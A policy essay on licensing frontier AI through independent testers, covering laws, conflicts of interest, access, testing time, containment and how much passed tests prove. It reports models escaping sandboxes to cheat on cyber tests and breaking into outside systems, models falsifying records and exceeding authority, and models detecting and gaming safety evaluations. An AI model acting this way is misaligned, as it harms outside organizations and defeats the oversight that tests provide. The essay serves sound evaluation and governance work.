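| Illinois SB 315 | It demonstrates competence, including expertise in frontier safety | No financial interest either way, and no pay tied to results | Yes, large developers from 2028 |

The European rule comes closest to requiring prerelease testing by outsiders. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of the advocacy group's comparison of AI companies, summarizes the requirement and its exceptions. A company that signs the Code can skip external evaluators if its model has already proved comparably safe, or if it can't secure any after reasonable efforts.

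GPT-6 Astra shows the problem with the exception for comparable safety. It did better than its predecessor in most of OpenAI's behavior tests but much worse in UK AISI's. If OpenAI had been able to skip external testing based on its own comparison, perhaps nobody would have found the worse result before release.

The exception for a failed search is a reasonable response to the shortage of testers, but it lets developers benefit from the shortage. Marlow could offer a low fee at two days' notice and then report that no qualified tester had accepted. A licensing authority could close this loophole by appointing a tester itself whenever a developer couldn't find one.

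California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on testers and auditors on September 9, 2026. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to decide by January 2028 how organizations can apply to become independent verification organizations (IVOs) and what could make them lose that status (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, how they manage conflicts of interest, and whether they are free of the assessed company's control. Lapses in cybersecurity can also count against an IVO, because a tester that lets a model's weights leak could do more harm than one that writes a careless report.

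SB 813 states, though, that developers in California don't have to hire an IVO to develop or deploy a model. The 2025 version offered them a large incentive to seek certification. It would have protected them from civil liability for harm caused by models that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Under the final law, an audit that meets the state's standards is relevant in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. This change was sensible because full immunity would have made a certificate so valuable that developers would have looked for whichever body granted it most readily.

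AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registration doesn't prove skill, because applicants mainly have to describe themselves, their standards and their procedures. The state must also announce prominently that it doesn't endorse them. The definition of an audit probably doesn't cover a pure capability test, because measuring whether Heron can break into a network is not an audit of Marlow's controls.

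The rules on conduct are more demanding. A registered auditor must keep its records for ten years and describe in its report anything it could not examine. It may not audit systems it helped design. It may not assign people to an audit if they worked for the audited company in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Earlier versions of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids only seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor may apply to the company as soon as the audit ends.

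Illinois went further than California by making outside audits compulsory, but its law does not require an outsider to test a model before release. Under SB 315, which became law in July 2026, large developers must have an annual audit starting in January 2028, or 90 days after they qualify as large if that is later. The audit covers compliance with the law and the company's internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the audit as the law's biggest departure from the California and New York laws. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

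NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Illinois legislators in May that compliance was impossible. Its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) argued that there were no recognized standards for frontier safety audits and no certified auditors, although companies would face penalties of up to $3 million. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few such standards exist for frontier models. Standards often come after a legal duty, however. American law required listed companies to publish audited accounts in the 1930s, but the accounting profession did not formally adopt general auditing standards until the late 1940s. In between, auditors approved the accounts of McKesson & Robbins, a drug company that had invented much of its inventory. Illinois can expect the first AI audits to be poor, which is a good reason not to let a license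 depend on them alone.

### Four conflicts that are hard to write rules for

**The developer pays the tester.** All the American rules above allow this. A ban on pay that depends on results protects the current report, but the developer can still choose a different tester for the next one. Suppose five developers each retain a different one of five verifiers. A verifier that loses its client then loses all its income, so Marlow can put pressure on its verifier just by being known for replacing those that cause trouble. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so Marlow could not ask for changes to the finished report first, but it could still hire another IVO the following year.

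People who have trained frontier models are often the best at testing them, so a strict ban on testers employing the developer's former staff would exclude much of the available talent. Shares are a bigger problem than past employment, because someone who still owns part of the developer gains if the model sells well. Selling the shares removes that interest, but former employees may still have friends at the developer or hope to return.

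Selling shares in an AI company may not be enough politically. Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, gave up Anthropic equity and moved across the country to lead CAISI in 2026. He lost the job after four days. White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It is hard to tell from the outside how much of their concern was an ordinary worry about conflicts of interest and how much was hostility to one company. Either way, his case may discourage other experts from giving up shares for a government job.

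**The tester needs the developer's goodwill.** A nonprofit that refuses all payment may still depend on Marlow for early access to the next model. If it publishes a harsh report on Heron, Marlow can choose a friendlier group next time, or offer two days of testing instead of three weeks. Rules about financial interests don't cover this, because no money changes hands. Even Apollo's work inside OpenAI depends on an agreement between them. The obvious remedy is a legal right of access, which the FRONTIER Act would give only to the IVO that the developer had retained. A nonprofit working outside that arrangement would still need Marlow's permission.

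**The government tester is also a customer.** In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its model's restrictions on autonomous weapons, Tom's Hardware reported. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". At the time, CAISI, which is part of a different federal department, had an agreement to test Anthropic's models. There is no evidence that the dispute affected those tests. But if a test could block a release, a company in Anthropic's position would have reason to fear that an unfavorable result was punishment. A government that depends on a model for its own work also has an incentive to overlook the model's faults.

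The NSA has a more specific conflict of interest because it breaks into foreign networks as part of its mission. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is a danger to hospitals but also useful to the NSA. The agency could be tempted to delay the public release while it used the model itself. Including a civilian body such as CAISI in the testing would help, as would requiring written reasons for any delay that a judge with clearance could review.

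### Assignment, pooled fees, rotation and disclosure

The main proposals for protecting testers' independence change who picks them, who pays them, how long they stay, or what they reveal.

The authority could assign testers. Marlow would apply for a license and learn which tester it had been given, so no tester would gain by pleasing Marlow. But testers may instead try to please the authority, including by finding dangers in the models of companies that officials dislike. Choosing at random from a list of qualified testers would reduce that risk, though only two or three may be qualified for any one kind of test.

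Pooled fees would separate payment from choice. Each developer would pay a levy into a common fund, and the fund would pay the testers. The money would be easy to find. A company that only just met the FRONTIER Act's spending test for a "very large" developer would be spending $3.3 billion a year on AI. A levy of 0.5% on five such companies would raise

5 × 0.005 × $3.33 billion = about $83 million a year

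However, the industry would lobby to keep the levy low, and whoever ran the fund would have great influence over the testers. A fixed fee per test also rewards testers for working quickly, so the authority would have to check the quality of their work.

Good evidence supports combining these two remedies, though it comes from factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

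The researchers changed several things at once, so the study can't show how much assignment or payment achieved alone. The repeat measurements may have mattered a great deal, and they are harder to copy in AI. Repeat measurements of a chimney should give similar numbers, but two honest teams may disagree about Heron because one was better at eliciting its abilities. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to defend letting developers choose and pay their own verifiers when the alternative costs about the same.

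Rotation would require Marlow to change verifiers every few years. A new verifier has less reason to defend old conclusions and may notice what its predecessor missed. But it also has to learn Marlow's systems, perhaps in the same month that Marlow submits its most capable model. If the market has only three verifiers, each will expect to work for Marlow again and may be lenient as a result. Rotating only the team leaders would preserve more knowledge, but the firm's income would still depend on Marlow.

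Disclosing testers' ties to the industry is the easiest remedy and the weakest. In their Carnegie report on California's law, Ziosi and colleagues call for a stronger evaluation and assessment ecosystem in the state. Their notes disclose, for example, that one member of the writing group now works at Anthropic and one adviser at OpenAI. Readers can take that into account, and the moves don't make the report wrong. But when nearly every qualified tester has some tie to the industry, disclosure doesn't help an authority find one without ties. It works best where the authority can respond by assigning another tester.

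### Can private testers replace government review?

Gottheimer, who wants mandatory government review, argued at an event on November 17 that outside groups are useful to developers but lack the capacity and clearances to do the government's job, according to MeriTalk.

He has a strong argument about clearances. The executive branch's capability threshold is classified, so a private tester without clearance couldn't find out what result would cross it. Tests of whether a model can help build nuclear weapons have a similar problem, because the people who know whether an answer is correct often aren't allowed to discuss it with outsiders. But private companies can hold clearances, as defense contractors do, so a licensing law could require some IVOs to maintain a cleared team. Building one would take time and exclude many good AI researchers, since generally only US citizens can get an American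 clearance.

His point about capacity applies to the government as well. Suppose five developers each submit six models or major updates a year, and each submission needs tests in four areas. If each test takes four people three weeks, the work comes to

5 × 6 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 1,440 person-weeks a year

At 45 working weeks per person, that is 32 full-time testers. This excludes the time needed to build new tests, which can be months, as it was for UK AISI's hardest range. It also assumes that submissions are spread evenly over the year. If three developers finished models in the same month, the authority would need 48 testers at once. These are small numbers for a government or an industry, but each of those people could probably earn far more at Marlow, and a virologist can't fill in for a missing network specialist.

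CAISI might not grow enough to meet that demand. Tom's Hardware reported in May that the center still had no permanent legal standing, which makes it easier for a later administration to shrink or redirect it. The NSA's future is more secure, but it has many other duties. Gottheimer's bill would let developers deploy a model if the government didn't finish its review in time, so a shortage of government testers would weaken the protection he wants.

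Licensed private verifiers could pay higher salaries and hire faster, particularly if a levy gave them a steady income. They could also work with a developer all year instead of arriving a month before release. But they have no track record yet. The FRONTIER Act's drafters evidently doubted that there would be enough of them, since the bill would require an annual report to Congress on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs. Developers would not have to retain an IVO until at least a year after the government licensed one with room for a client, so the duty would never begin if no organization qualified.

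Gottheimer is right about replacement, at least for weapons tests that depend on secret knowledge, but that doesn't justify leaving private verifiers out. Much of the testing that a license needs, including safeguard and behavior tests, requires little or no classified information. His bill centers on cyber and weapons capabilities, so by itself it might miss a model that misreports its work or exceeds its authority, the kind of problem that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

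The best arrangement would probably give classified tests to government bodies and most other tests to private verifiers that the authority assigns and pays from a pooled fund. The authority would still need some expert testers of its own to repeat a sample of the verifiers' tests. Otherwise, if a verifier found nothing, the authority couldn't tell whether Heron was safe or the verifier hadn't tried very hard.

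## Access, time and containment during testing

How much outside testers can learn about Heron depends on how much access Marlow gives them, and for how long. Someone with an ordinary account and three days will learn far less than a team with a month and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. But deeper access can expose secrets, longer testing can delay the release, and a capable model with its safeguards off can do real damage during the test.

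### Levels of access

| What testers get | Question it helps them answer | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | Can a criminal with an ordinary account get dangerous help? | Little, apart from the jailbreaks that testers find |
| A version without safeguards | What could Heron do if its refusals and filters failed? | A login that gives a thief an unrestricted Heron |
| Visible reasoning | Did Heron fail a task, or hold back because it suspected a test? | Reasoning that competitors could use to train their own models |
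| Fine-tuning | Can more training bring out hidden abilities or remove refusals? | Data and methods for making Heron more dangerous |
| The weights and the activity inside the model | Is Heron concealing something that its answers don't reveal? | Heron itself, if the weights leave Marlow's servers |
| Internal records | Do Marlow's own tests and training data support its claims? | Trade secrets and a list of known weaknesses |

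*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three classes. Black-box access covers the first three rows, where testers send the model text and read what it writes. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning and a limited view of the model's internal calculations. White-box access lets testers see all of those calculations and change them. Access to internal records is separate, because a developer can share documents without giving access to the model, or give access to the model without sharing documents.

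Even a little grey-box access can save testers a lot of time. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one. Suppose Heron answers a yes-or-no question with a single word, and picks the dangerous one 0.1% of the time. Testers who see only the answers would have to ask about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once. If they could also see the probabilities, they could read off the 0.1% after asking once. But an outsider can use the same probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture.

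White-box access matters most when a model may be hiding an ability. Researchers have used it on open models to find harmful behavior that they had missed when they only asked the models questions. Marlow could give testers this access without handing over Heron's weights, either through an interface to its servers or at its offices.

Developers mostly grant black-box access. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave METR the final version, a version without safeguards, the raw chain of thought and a setup guide, according to METR (2026). OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Developers have occasionally gone further, for instance by letting testers fine-tune a model or giving UK AISI and CAISI details of their filters. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside tester that had received white-box access to a closed model.

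One proposal sets out three standard access packages. Access Level 1 combines black-box access with basic documents, and would suit minor updates and low-risk models. Level 2 adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and more detail on the developer's own tests, and would be used for models that are much more capable than earlier ones. Level 3 adds white-box access and the developer's full test reports, and would be used for large jumps in capability when the decision to release depends on the results.

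Under a license, that decision always depends on the results. By this reasoning, every major new model would need a level of access that no developer of closed models has tried giving to outsiders. It would be more realistic for now to require Level 2 access, which Charnock and colleagues think developers can clearly provide. The authority could then order white-box tests on the developer's premises when it suspects that a model is hiding something.

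Developers have some reason to worry about leaks. In 2026, attackers stole an API key (a password that lets a program use a model) from METR, and later probed its public systems. The key worked only for models already on the market, and METR believes nobody reached sensitive information. A stolen key to an unrestricted Heron would be far worse. To limit such damage, METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. A license could require testers to follow similar rules and to use keys that expire quickly and work only from approved machines.

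### Working inside the company

Testers who use a model through an interface can't see how its developer uses it. In an embedded assessment, testers work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access like that of employees who do similar work. They can question engineers, read internal records and test the systems that monitor and restrict the company's own AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) that embedded access can be safer than remote access because the company controls the computers and the rooms.

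METR ran the first test of this kind in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring systems and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to do the same at OpenAI, also for three weeks. They worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The public got only a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. OpenAI told the testers that it had since fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A licensing authority should insist that testers verify such fixes.

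In September, Charnock and colleagues recommended that developers start hosting embedded assessments immediately, in at least three areas:

- the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, including whether anyone reviews the alerts in time;
- the security controls and permissions that limit what those agents can reach;
- the alignment of the models, from training through to use.

They want the work to be continuous because internal systems change all the time, and they want a targeted investigation after any serious incident. Testers would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive details from it, but not findings that merely make the company look bad. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body. If that failed, the worst problems should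 eventually go to a government body.

Developers object that testers may overhear trade secrets and that testers' notes may end up in court. A federal judge, for example, ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues concede that, in a voluntary system, a company that lets testers in takes on legal risks that its more secretive rivals avoid. A license would remove that disadvantage because those rivals would have to let testers in too.

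On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to have independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said that OpenAI would give outsiders similar access, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Six days later Anthropic named its first partner, Accenture, a consulting company it already did business with. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

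Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on October 15, gives six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological part of an Anthropic risk report, has less access and needs approval to publish.

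OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against it. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI is sharing some of the material its own staff use, including source code and training data, according to ITPro.

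These are worthwhile projects, but they fall short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out that Apollo's terms let OpenAI choose which employees the testers may interview and withhold information on security, technical or intellectual property grounds. thezvi added that the testers can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Anthropic's terms for METR are much closer to employee access, but a security consultant objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can examine only a small part of a frontier company's work. Both companies' arrangements are voluntary.

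### A 30-day testing window

The EU Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Testers have often had much less. Apollo and UK AISI got less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. METR had three weeks with OpenAI's o3 the same year, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*.

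Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 business days, so a 30-day window would roughly match the European standard. Suppose Marlow hands over Heron on the morning of day 1. Some of the work can overlap:

| Days | Work | Main risk to the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Setup: confirm that this is the right version, check the containment, install tools and repeat a few of Marlow's tests | A missing permission stops everyone |
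| 4–10 | Elicitation: vary the instructions, tools and computing budget, and start attacking the safeguards | Testers settle for a weak result |
| 6–19 | Human trial: 40 volunteers plan a task on paper, half of them with Heron's help | Recruitment was not finished by day 1 |
| 8–17 | Long tasks: replica networks, research problems and behavior tests | The logs reveal a faulty setup, and the runs have to start again |
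| 20–25 | Retesting: examine a repaired version of Heron | The repair fails, or causes a new problem |
| 26–30 | Report: write up the results and let Marlow check for errors and trade secrets | Marlow disputes a finding |

Testers can finish long tasks in less calendar time by running them in parallel. Each run on UK AISI's hardest range takes about 15 hours and costs about $168, so twelve runs in a row would take seven and a half days. A team with twelve copies of the network could finish them in less than a day, for about $2,000. Checking the logs for cheating takes most of the remaining time.

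Follow-up work also suffers when time is short. In 2025, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, and at first thought attackers couldn't use them. After further analysis, it combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). A team that had to report on the day it found the flaws might have called them harmless.

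The retest is the tightest part of the schedule. Suppose testers discover a jailbreak on day 12 and tell Marlow at once, and Marlow delivers a retrained Heron on day 20. Because the weights have changed, the testers need to retry the old jailbreak, look for new ones, and repeat a sample of the capability and behavior tests, all within six days. If they jailbreak the model again on day 25, Marlow has no time for a second repair unless the law pauses the testing period.

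Some important tests, such as the eight-week Boston trial with laboratory beginners, don't fit into a month. The paper exercise in the schedule is a weak replacement. With 20 people in each group, it would have only about an even chance of detecting that Heron had raised the success rate from 20% to 50%. A month is also rarely enough to build a demanding new test, so an authority has to build such tests between applications to have them ready when a model arrives.

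A month is also too short to observe how a model behaves over months of use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on its own for long periods. Limited internal use revealed failures that the company's prerelease tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do. A period of monitored internal use before the window opens would catch some of these failures, but it carries its own risks.

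### The cost of delay

During a month of testing, a hospital can't use Heron to find the holes in its network. The loss is greatest in cybersecurity, because the same skills help attackers and defenders, and an attacker may already have a comparable model from elsewhere. Patients may also wait longer for a drug that the model would have helped discover. Charnock and colleagues, who favor longer testing, accept that it may delay releases. They add that a developer may change its model so much during the 20 days that the released version is different from the one tested.

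If Marlow gives testers checkpoints while it is still training Heron, they can build their tools and find the likely weak points before the testing window opens. Embedded testers would already know the company's systems. But early results can't replace the final tests, because abilities may appear late. OpenAI noticed the jump in Astra's hacking ability only about a month before it released the model.

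Testing can also run in parallel with other work. Marlow needs time anyway to finish its own tests, prepare its servers and brief its customers. If that takes 20 days and 30 days of outside testing start on the same day, the license delays the release by 10 days. This works only if Marlow stops changing the model during the testing or has the testers check each change.

Staged release is the best way to allow defensive uses during testing. The authority could let vetted hospitals and security companies use Heron while the tests continue, much as OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group first. Someone would have to choose the group fairly, and a criminal could steal one of its accounts, but a few hundred accounts are much easier to monitor than millions.

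A fixed 30-day wait would make each major model arrive a month late, but the same number would still arrive each year. That number would fall if there were too few testers and applications began to queue, so a staff shortage is a bigger threat to innovation than the length of the wait. Accidents cause delays too. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face break-in had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues). The objection that waiting slows development is strong against a full month for every small update, but much weaker against a month for a model that can do dangerous things its predecessor couldn't.

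### Accidents during testing

Testing a frontier model can be more dangerous than ordinary use. In a cyber capability test, testers switch off the model's safeguards, tell it to break into computers, and leave it running for hours trying to raise its score. Containment may then be the only protection for everyone outside the test.

Containment failed several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in their sandbox during a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broke into the systems that Hugging Face uses to serve its customers. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

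METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI finding out what had happened, but needed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to go through, so they relied heavily on AI analysis, which cost about $400,000 and was often unreliable. According to Charnock and colleagues, the two organizations could not question the model involved and estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10% of the agents' activity.

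Anthropic later disclosed that it had misconfigured some of its cybersecurity tests. Models that should have been isolated had internet access, and they got into the systems of three outside organizations. Anthropic did not notice at first. In August, it emerged that one of Meta's models had reached the internet through another misconfigured test and compromised a company's systems.

OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, while at Anthropic and Meta someone had left a way out of the sandbox. Stronger sandboxes would help with the first problem. The second calls for a routine check before each test, which takes little effort and should be within any competent tester's ability.

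Outside testers can make the same mistakes. On August 4, OpenAI announced that two of its external testing partners had found cases in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. It attributed them to the test configurations and controls in combination with the models' growing abilities. A license that requires more outside testing will put unrestricted models in more places, so it needs containment rules that cover developers, contractors and government testers alike:

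- The test network has no connection to the internet. If a task involves websites, testers simulate them, as UK AISI did for Astra.
- People who did not build the sandbox inspect it before the test, and have a capable model try to escape from it.
- The sandbox contains no working passwords, customer data or other access to real systems.
- Monitoring covers every run, the model can't alter the logs, and someone on duty can stop the test at any hour.
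- If a model contacts an outside system, the test stops automatically, and the tester promptly warns the system's owner and the authority.

The rules should depend on what the model can do in the test. A written chemistry exam needs secure storage for the answers, but not a sealed network. A test in which Heron runs its own code for 15 hours needs all five protections.

Strict containment makes some tests less realistic. A model may detect that a simulated internet is fake and behave better than it would on the real one. The authority should usually accept that loss, because the alternative is to experiment on the computers of people who never agreed to it. Small testing groups may also be unable to afford a secure facility. They could work at the developer's offices, or in a shared laboratory run by the authority, where they would depend less on the developer.

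## How much a passed test proves

Suppose that testers give Heron 100 office jobs, each with an opportunity to exceed its authority, and it never does. This record doesn't establish the zero failure rate that Marlow would like to report. A model that misbehaves in one job out of 50 would still get through 100 jobs without a failure 13% of the time.

### What the number of runs can show

If a model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually treat a failure rate as plausible until it would make the observed result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still plausible, called the 95% upper bound:

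p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures at that rate in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

To support a claim that a model fails in no more than one in a thousand runs, testers need about 3,000 runs if they see no failures and about 4,700 if they see one.

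Automated tests can reach these numbers, but trials with human volunteers can't come close. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on UK AISI's hardest network range cost $168, and at that price 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000. A frontier developer could afford that, though someone would also have to check 3,000 logs for cheating.

Small samples also make it hard to compare models. Claude Mythos Preview finished UK AISI's earlier range in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version finished it in 6 of 10. The exact 95% confidence intervals for those success rates are wide and overlap, running from about 7% to 65% and from 26% to 88%. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. To have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 30% from one of 60%, testers would need about 42 runs of each version.

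One success on a capability test shows that the model can do the task, so three successes in ten attempts are more than enough. If the model never succeeds, it may or may not have the ability.

### When the runs mislead

The formula assumes that each run is a fresh draw, like a coin toss. Testers often run the same few tasks many times, and a model that handles a task well once will probably do so again. Suppose they give Heron 25 tasks and run each 40 times, for 1,000 runs in all. A standard correction for this kind of repetition is

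effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of runs per task and r measures how alike the runs on one task are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If r is 0.2, the 1,000 runs are worth about 114, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to 2.6%. If r is 1, they are worth only 25, and the bound is 11%. When Heron never fails, the testers can't estimate r from their data, so the safest policy is to use more tasks and fewer repeats. A shared mistake, such as a tool that doesn't work, can spoil all 1,000 runs at once.

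Even a perfect bound on the failure rate applies only to tasks like the ones in the test. Users will ask for things that no tester thought of, and criminals will search for requests that work. An average failure rate of one in a thousand offers little protection against an attacker who can find a request that makes the model fail.

Replaying real tasks helps testers estimate how a model will behave in ordinary use. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks with GPT-6 Astra, and its monitor flagged 34 cases. If the tasks were independent, the rate of flagged cases is between 0.04% and 0.09%, a far narrower range than a hundred invented scenarios could give. However, the tasks came from OpenAI's engineers, who aren't typical customers, and the count includes only what the monitor noticed.

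### Weak elicitation

If Heron fails to break into a network during a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have known how to bring the ability out. Charnock and colleagues attribute missed abilities partly to testers' limited access, information and time. For instance, usage limits on the commercial product may prevent testers from running a test enough times.

A method that works well on one model can fail on another. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues asked models whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. Questions that drew out this ability very well in one model sometimes produced near-chance results in another, so they chose a separate set of questions for each model. A licensing authority that gave every model the same instructions in the interest of fairness could underestimate what some of them can do.

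One sign of weak elicitation is a score that is still rising when the computing budget runs out, as Mythos Preview's was on UK AISI's range. Testers can also have another team try independently. If that team gets a much better result, the first team's failure was weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. An authority could check the testers by training a model to have a hidden ability and seeing whether they find it, much as airport inspectors send fake weapons through scanners.

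Testing cannot rule out a better method of drawing out a capability that nobody has tried yet. A result that a model lacks a capability should therefore state the working days and computing cost that went into the test, so that the authority can compare them with the effort an attacker might make.

### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in real use. The simplest way to detect this recognition is to read the model's chain of thought for remarks about being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this for a reinforcement learning run that was part of training OpenAI's o3. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that, on alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over the run. The run was meant to improve capabilities, came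 before any safety training, and included no alignment tests, so the model had not been taught to look for them.

A model's remarks about being tested give only a minimum for how often it notices, since it can notice a test without mentioning it. On one test of whether o3 would falsify records, reasoning about oversight or grading fell from 54.9% of samples late in training to 2.7% in the released model, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest or had learned not to write down its reasoning about the graders.

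Asking a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test gives a better idea of whether it can tell. Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 models classify them. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time, and the weakest models about 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's actual traffic. A model might also answer dishonestly.

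Newer models seem to be more aware that they are being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card excerpts in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Chinese models went from showing almost no awareness to showing nearly as much as American models within a few months, according to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026).

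Anthropic looks for awareness of being tested inside the model as well as in its words. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, its testers found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card reports neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The criticism is fair because an authority can't correct a test result without knowing whether awareness made it look better or worse.

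Studies that measure the effect disagree about its direction. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test. The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

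The model's behavior depended on what it thought the testers wanted. When it correctly guessed that they were checking whether it respected warnings, it did so 61.3% of the time. When it thought they were checking whether it could resist malicious instructions hidden in its material, it respected the warnings only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took them for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then ran an experiment in which telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved its score a lot, in opposite directions. They matched tests to real cases only approximately, and their sample of six models was small.

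Other evidence, however, suggests that models behave better when they think they are being tested. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes tasks for robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The episodes were not randomly assigned to these two groups, so they may have differed in other ways. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran one test with and without a line describing it as a benchmark of behavior, and changed nothing else. Adding the line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used a single artificial scenario, and peralice calls the result very tentative. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Ivanov quotes in a forum post, reports a moderate rise in misaligned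 behavior when testers suppressed the model's internal sense of being tested.

These results rule out a simple correction, such as subtracting ten points from every score. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, also warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the benchmarks measure.

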